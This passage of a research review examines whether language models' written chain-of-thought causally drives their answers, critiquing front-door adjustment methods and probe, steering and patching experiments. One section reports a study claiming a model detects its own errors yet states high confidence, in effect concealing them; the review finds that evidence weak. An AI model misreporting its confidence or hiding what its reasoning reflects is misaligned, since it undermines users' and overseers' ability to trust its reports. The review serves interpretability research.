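The last of these is closer to one minus the probability in the formula. If nine out of ten texts lead to the original answer, its estimated probability should be 0.9, but the method uses 0.1. The final score is therefore highest for answers that change when the facts in the documents change, even though the reasoning stays similar. Like Wu and colleagues' score, it measures sensitivity to the documents.

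Zhao and colleagues compared all three of these methods with self-consistency voting on four sets of questions with supporting documents. These are the average percentages of exactly matching answers:

| Model | Voting | Wu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 20.6 | 21.4 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36.3 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 40.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 |

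The two earlier methods beat voting by less than two points on average, and when used with LLaMA-3, both did worse than voting on the WikiHop dataset. The newest method beat voting by about 3 to 4 points, but its advantage depends heavily on which facts it alters. When Zhao and colleagues altered the least relevant facts instead, LLaMA-3's average fell from 40.6% to 37.2%, less than a point above voting. This fits the idea that the method works by finding answers that depend on the relevant documents.

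### What could influence the prompt

U can confound the prompt and the answer only if it influences the prompt. When a researcher gives a model a question from a benchmark, nothing inside the model influences the choice of question. Yang and colleagues note that supplying a concrete prompt can count as fixing the value of Q. In that case, P(A | do(Q = q)) is the distribution of answers the model gives to q. Researchers can estimate it by sampling, and self-consistency voting already picks its most common answer.

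Hidden variation can still affect both the reasoning and the answer, for example if a provider switches between two model versions. But if the prompt is chosen independently of the version, the raw comparison between prompts is already correct. In the coin-flip row of the second table of the numerical test, the raw gap equals the true effect of 0.16, but applying the formula gives an estimate of 0.22.

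The arrow Q ← U makes more sense for the training data, where a writer's stereotype can influence both the question and the answer. In the trained model, that association becomes a causal effect of the prompt's wording. If the phrase "Black receptionist" makes the model more likely to choose that person, the effect runs along Q → A or Q → R → A, and a perfect estimate of P(A | do(Q)) would include all of it.

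In the receptionist example, one representative text says that racist stereotypes link Black people to crime, then blames the Black receptionist. If we treat the stereotype as a separate variable U, it has shaped the reasoning, so the front-door criterion fails. If we treat it as part of the model's response to the prompt, the formula has nothing to remove.

The model version can sometimes influence the prompt. In a long conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of the next prompt, and users may phrase a question differently depending on which version they have been talking to. The version could then influence the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, which would make it a confounder in transcripts pooled across versions. The front-door formula wouldn't remove this confounding because the version also influences the reasoning.

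### Better answers and identified effects

The best argument for these methods is that they aim to estimate the answer a model would give if accidental features of the wording and the demonstrations mattered less, rather than to predict its response to one particular prompt. With the test question fixed, Q can stand for those features alone. It then makes sense to pair the same reasoning with several sets of demonstrations and average the answers, because the model is still answering the same question.

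If the bias acts mostly after the reasoning, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, the missing arrow would also cause limited error. In the numerical example with a weak influence on R, the formula gave 0.24, much closer to the true 0.20 than the raw gap of 0.40. An assumption that holds only approximately can therefore still be good enough to improve a vote.

This is a reasonable defence of the methods as ways to get better answers. But researchers can average over wordings and demonstrations by running the question with many of each, and that average doesn't require a hidden common cause. The formula may have inspired a useful design without describing what the finished method estimates.

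Higher accuracy doesn't show whether a method has identified a causal effect. Suppose a prompt containing a professor's wrong suggestion makes the model choose that answer 80% of the time. An exact estimate of P(A | do(Q)) gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.8. A method that reliably returns the right answer has estimated this quantity badly, even though its users would prefer that answer. Lower bias scores don't show it either, because an accurate estimate for a biased model should also be biased.

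A direct test would compare the front-door formula's estimate with a known effect. An experimenter could flip a coin to choose between two hidden instructions, and let the instruction influence both which version of a question the model receives and how it answers. An analyst who can't see the instructions would apply the formula to the transcripts. The experimenter would then assign the versions at random and measure their true effect on the answer.

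If the model receives the instruction only after it finishes reasoning, and can no longer see the question when it answers, all three conditions hold and the two results should agree. If it receives the instruction before it starts reasoning, the instruction can also slant the reasoning, and the estimate should be wrong in the same way as in the numerical example.

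## Intervening on the model's hidden states

The front-door methods treat the confounder as unobservable. But if the model forms a belief about the answer while reading the prompt, that belief is a candidate for the common cause U. It must be present somewhere in the network's activations, so researchers with access to them can try to measure and alter it.

A hidden state is the list of numbers that the network computes for one token at one layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from hidden states, such as the answer the model will give. Steering means adding a fixed vector to hidden states to change the model's behavior in a chosen way. Activation patching means replacing hidden states in one run with hidden states from another.

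### Decoding the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five ordinary models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of two-choice question. In one, the model had to decide whether a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning. Their probe compared this state with the average difference between the states that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no". The table gives the range of results across the five models on 500 new questions per task.

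| Task | AUROC for the final answer | Change in accuracy from writing reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10 to +12 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1 to +3 points |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7 to +11 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 0 to +24 points |

The probes generally did worse on tasks where reasoning helped more. In Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, task difficulty also affected how often models kept writing after the answer was decodable. Stopping the models early reduced token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy.

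Reasoning may still affect the answer even when the answer can be decoded from the hidden state. The hidden state may predict the answer because it leads to certain reasoning, which then leads to the answer (U → R → A). When a model always picks the most likely token, the prompt determines everything that follows, so a powerful enough classifier could predict every answer from the prompt alone. Simple probes reduce this problem, but they can still pick up a property of the question that correlates with the answer even though the network never uses it.

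Written reasoning can also change an answer that a model's hidden states already favour. On the anachronism questions, where the probes were almost perfect, Cox and colleagues replaced correct reasoning with reasoning that implied the opposite answer, which changed more than half of each model's answers. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments with dots and wrong arguments, the models mostly kept their answers when the reasoning was removed but often changed them when it was misleading.

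A probe could in principle supply the values of U for the back-door formula, but an imperfect probe leaves some of the confounding in place. In the earlier invented example, a hidden leaning produced a spurious gap of 36 points. If a probe identifies that leaning correctly 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to anything else, adjusting for the probe's output reduces the gap only to about 17 points.

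### Steering towards another answer

Cox and colleagues tested whether their signal affects the answer by taking questions that a model had answered correctly and adding the probe's vector to push the model towards the wrong answer. They compared this with adding random vectors of the same length at right angles to the probe's. The probe's vector changed more answers in every model and task. Random vectors also changed many answers, with flip rates levelling off near 50%, as expected if the model were guessing between two options. The contrast was clearest in the larger models, where random vectors changed fewer answers. In a reasoning model, neither kind of vector changed many answers.

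Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. For each question from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, the models had to decide whether to call a software tool. Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. These early readings agreed with readings at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

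The researchers then added or subtracted the average difference between the hidden states that preceded the two decisions. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed at the strongest setting, based on 100 questions in each direction.

| Model and benchmark | From tool to no tool | From no tool to tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, thinking switched off | 18% | 29% |
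| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, thinking switched off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar strength from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from disturbance in general. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then justified setting the volume to 100 and did so.

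Steering changed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first. This suggests that part of the effect passes through the written reasoning, as in the "Baby Shark" case. But the experimenters applied the vector at every reasoning token, so the larger effect may simply come from more steering in total.

In both studies, steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning and its answer. The results therefore show that the steered direction matters at some point in the run, but not that the model's belief before reasoning determined the answer. They also don't separate steering's effect through the written reasoning from its direct effect on the answer. The nested comparison used for hints could separate the two, with steering in place of the hint.

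The text written under steering gives some indication of whether steering changes the answer through the written reasoning or bypasses it. Cox and colleagues found two common patterns when steering produced a wrong answer. Sometimes the model stated a false premise that supported the answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". At other times its premises were true but the answer did not follow from them, which suggests that steering bypassed the reasoning. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* also reports that models from three families invented support for the steered answer, though less often on questions that need step-by-step mathematics.

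The false premises have a second possible explanation. Steering towards "plausible" may have changed what the model retrieved about Messi, and the model may then have reasoned normally from the wrong fact. In that case, the vector would have changed a premise rather than an answer chosen in advance.

### A signal that predicts errors but doesn't correct them

A hidden signal can predict an outcome well and still be of little use for changing it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem was wrong, using the hidden state at the end of the complete solution. They trained the probes on 100 problems and tested them on 200 others. The best result was an AUROC of about 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five repeated attempts and 0.67 for the model's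 stated confidence. For four other models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, the probe scored between 0.72 and 0.85.

After only the first step of the reasoning, the 3B model's probe scored 0.79, while a classifier based on the words in that step scored 0.59. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones, so Yuan and colleagues conclude that it detects its errors but conceals them. The evidence for concealment is weak. The word classifier had only the first step, whereas the hidden state also carries information about the question, including its difficulty. A word-frequency classifier also misses much of what a careful reader would find in the text.

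To control for problem difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For the 3B model, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones. Two other models showed similar differences, but Qwen2.5-14B showed almost none (0.50 and 0.45). In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, right solutions had the higher average error score, but the difference was not significant. Each comparison used only the 13 to 24 problems that had both right and wrong solutions.

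They then tried to use the signal to improve accuracy:

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the error direction during generation (best setting) | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Keep the solution with the lowest error score out of 12, compared with a random one | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Ask the model to revise every solution | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Mix in hidden states from a correct solution, half and half | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |
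| Subtract the error direction on problems with mixed outcomes | 65% → 65% | 33% → 47% |

Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. On this view, the quality of the computation would affect both the signal and the answer, but the signal would not affect the answer.

This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Choosing among finished solutions and asking for revisions don't change the signal, so they don't test its effect. If the probe could separate right from wrong solutions to the same problem with an AUROC near 0.95, it should choose much better than chance. Its choices were poor, so a large part of that score probably reflects differences between problems.

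The half-and-half mixture destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text, but an equally large random change might have done the same. Replacing the hidden states completely did less damage to the 3B model (35% correct) than mixing them. In the last row, the edit may even have helped the 7B model, but the percentages fit a sample of just 15 problems, in which case the model solved only two more. The evidence supports the claim that these particular edits did not reliably correct the reasoning, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion.

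### Patching the positions of the reasoning

The studies so far alter a belief. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, instead test whether the answer depends on the hidden states at the positions of the reasoning text. They run the model once with reasoning and once without. Then they copy hidden states from the run without reasoning into the reasoning positions of the other run, one layer at a time, and measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls. As a placebo, they patch the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. If D_R is the fall from patching the reasoning and D_C the fall from the placebo, the score for a layer is

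mediation index = (D_R − D_C) / (D_R + D_C)

The index is zero when the placebo causes the larger fall or when both falls are tiny. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2, with the smaller from the placebo, give an index of 0.5.

On 20 questions from StrategyQA, the index was above zero in only a few layers of most models. Averaged over all layers, it was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.007 for the much larger Phi-4, 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and zero for Qwen3-4B. The researchers conclude that training for reasoning matters more than size. Their results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which is probably a mistake. On school word problems, the index tended to be higher when the solution required longer calculations.

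A low index is hard to interpret. By the later layers, the network may have moved information from the reasoning to other positions, where the patch can't remove it. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat a low value as proof that the model didn't use its reasoning. The index can also be low because the placebo has a large effect. If patching the reasoning and patching parts of the question both lower the log-probability by 2, the index is zero, even though the answer depends heavily on the reasoning.

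### Moving one hidden state into a direct answer

Patching in the opposite direction tests what the hidden states of the reasoning can contribute. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had two models solve 1,319 school word problems with written reasoning. They then gave the models the same problems with an instruction to state only the final number. They copied the hidden state of a single token from the reasoning into the last position of this second prompt and let the model continue.

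| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct when told to give only the number | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row is less remarkable than it looks because the researchers tried nearly every token of the reasoning at about half the layers, which can mean thousands of patches per problem. With 500 independent patches that each had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 99.3% of problems. The success rate per patch is more informative. For Llama, it was about 20% in early layers and 30% in middle and late ones.

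The text the model wrote after a patch explains much of this success. In one problem, three cats each eat 60 grams of food twice a day, and the model has to calculate how long 720 grams will last. The original reasoning left out the number of cats and gave six days. After the experimenters copied the hidden state of the word "need" from that reasoning, the model wrote out a new calculation, despite being told to give only a number, and got two days.

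Patches that led Llama to write out its full reasoning succeeded 62.5% of the time. When the model still gave only a final answer, the rate was 10.8%, barely above the 8.7% without any patch. Many patches therefore seem to have restarted the reasoning instead of supplying a finished solution. In the same paper, early tokens and verbs worked better than the numbers in the calculations, which fits this interpretation.

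Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether any disturbance to the hidden states would produce the correct answer. They replaced the hidden states in successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of the patches still produced the correct answer. Vectors closer to the original worked more often. The content of the hidden state therefore matters, but this control can't show which part of the content is responsible. A state copied from reasoning about a different problem would be a better test. If it worked equally well, the patch would be carrying a tendency to reason in writing rather than information about the solution.

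### Features shared by two ways of answering

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* alters smaller parts of a hidden state using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the state as a combination of a few active features. The experimenters record which features are active when a model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. They then remove the features active in both cases and measure how much the probability of the answer falls.

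Across five models and four datasets, removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing equally many features that were active in only one of the two cases. The difference remained when both removals changed the hidden state by the same amount. However, the amount of overlap only weakly predicted the size of the effect. Above-median overlap made an above-median effect only 8% more likely.

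A common cause could also produce the large effect that the paper treats as a sign of faithful reasoning. A belief formed while reading the question could activate the same features and cause the answer whether or not the model writes reasoning first. The intervention changes the features when the model answers but doesn't change the reasoning text, so it can't show whether the text contributed to the answer.

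The models that Li and colleagues studied have no reasoning text to edit, so researchers can only intervene on their hidden states. Setting one of the six internal steps to zero changed roughly 10% to 20% of answers, sometimes more, in several models on school word problems, and mostly less than 10% on commonsense questions. Internal steps often directly influenced much later ones, whereas written steps mainly influenced the next step.

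### When the test changes the mechanism

All of these experiments assume that a model works much the same way during a test as it normally does. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) from Brown University argue that this assumption can fail. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, 256 three-digit addition problems with reasoning in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the reasoning reads "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546".

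The first experiment changed one digit in the text, for example turning the second 511 into 611. A model that adds the numbers as written should continue with 641. Averaged over the steps, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. When it only had to copy the finished total, it followed an altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

This result could mean that the steps are often irrelevant. Or, as Kang and colleagues suggest, the model may normally use the steps but stop relying on them when it detects an inconsistency. The edited text is inconsistent because the correct 511 still appears just before the false 611. When the researchers let the model continue freely, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of 60 hand-checked cases and carried it through to a wrong total in 3.3%.

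To test their explanation, they recorded the network's attention in unedited runs, meaning how strongly each position draws on each earlier one. They then imposed these patterns on the runs with an altered digit, so that the network could not redirect its attention away from the error. For the second sum, the results were:

| Attention during the edited run | Follows the altered number |
|---|---|
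| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Fixed to patterns from unedited runs | 73.3% |

The middle row is the control. Fixing the attention doesn't by itself make the model follow the error, so it must matter which attention pattern is imposed. The result is good evidence that an edit can hide a dependence that exists in ordinary runs. But it comes from one model on a task that the model may be able to solve without any steps, and most of the other steps showed a weaker effect or none. Imposing attention patterns is also artificial, and may force the network to use a number that it would normally check against the rest of the text.

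Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks compensated for a disabled component, which made the component appear unimportant. The bias can also go the other way. In other work they cite, an intervention activated a pathway that normally has no influence.

### Controls and what they leave open

A patch sets every variable that the hidden state encodes, not only the one under study. If a state encodes both a predicted answer and a tendency to write out steps, replacing it changes both, and the experiment measures their combined effect. Patching in random vectors of equal length, or patching at placebo positions, helps rule out general damage as the explanation, but it doesn't separate two meaningful variables that change together. To separate them, the experimenter needs a patch that changes one and preserves the other, such as a state from a different problem with the same format.

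A null result is hard to interpret, because the experimenter may have intervened in the wrong place or with the wrong strength. Kang and colleagues also altered the number inside the network, one layer at a time. When they altered it in any of layers 5 to 19, the model mostly followed the altered number. When they altered it in an earlier or later layer, the model mostly gave the original result. Someone who had altered only a late layer would have concluded that the number didn't matter.

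Before interpreting a null result, researchers can check that the same method works in a case where they already know the effect, try several layers and strengths, and confirm that the model still writes coherent text. Cox and colleagues did part of this by leaving out settings with fewer than 20 readable answers. But leaving out unreadable answers selects cases after the intervention, and the questions that still get readable answers under strong steering may differ from the rest.
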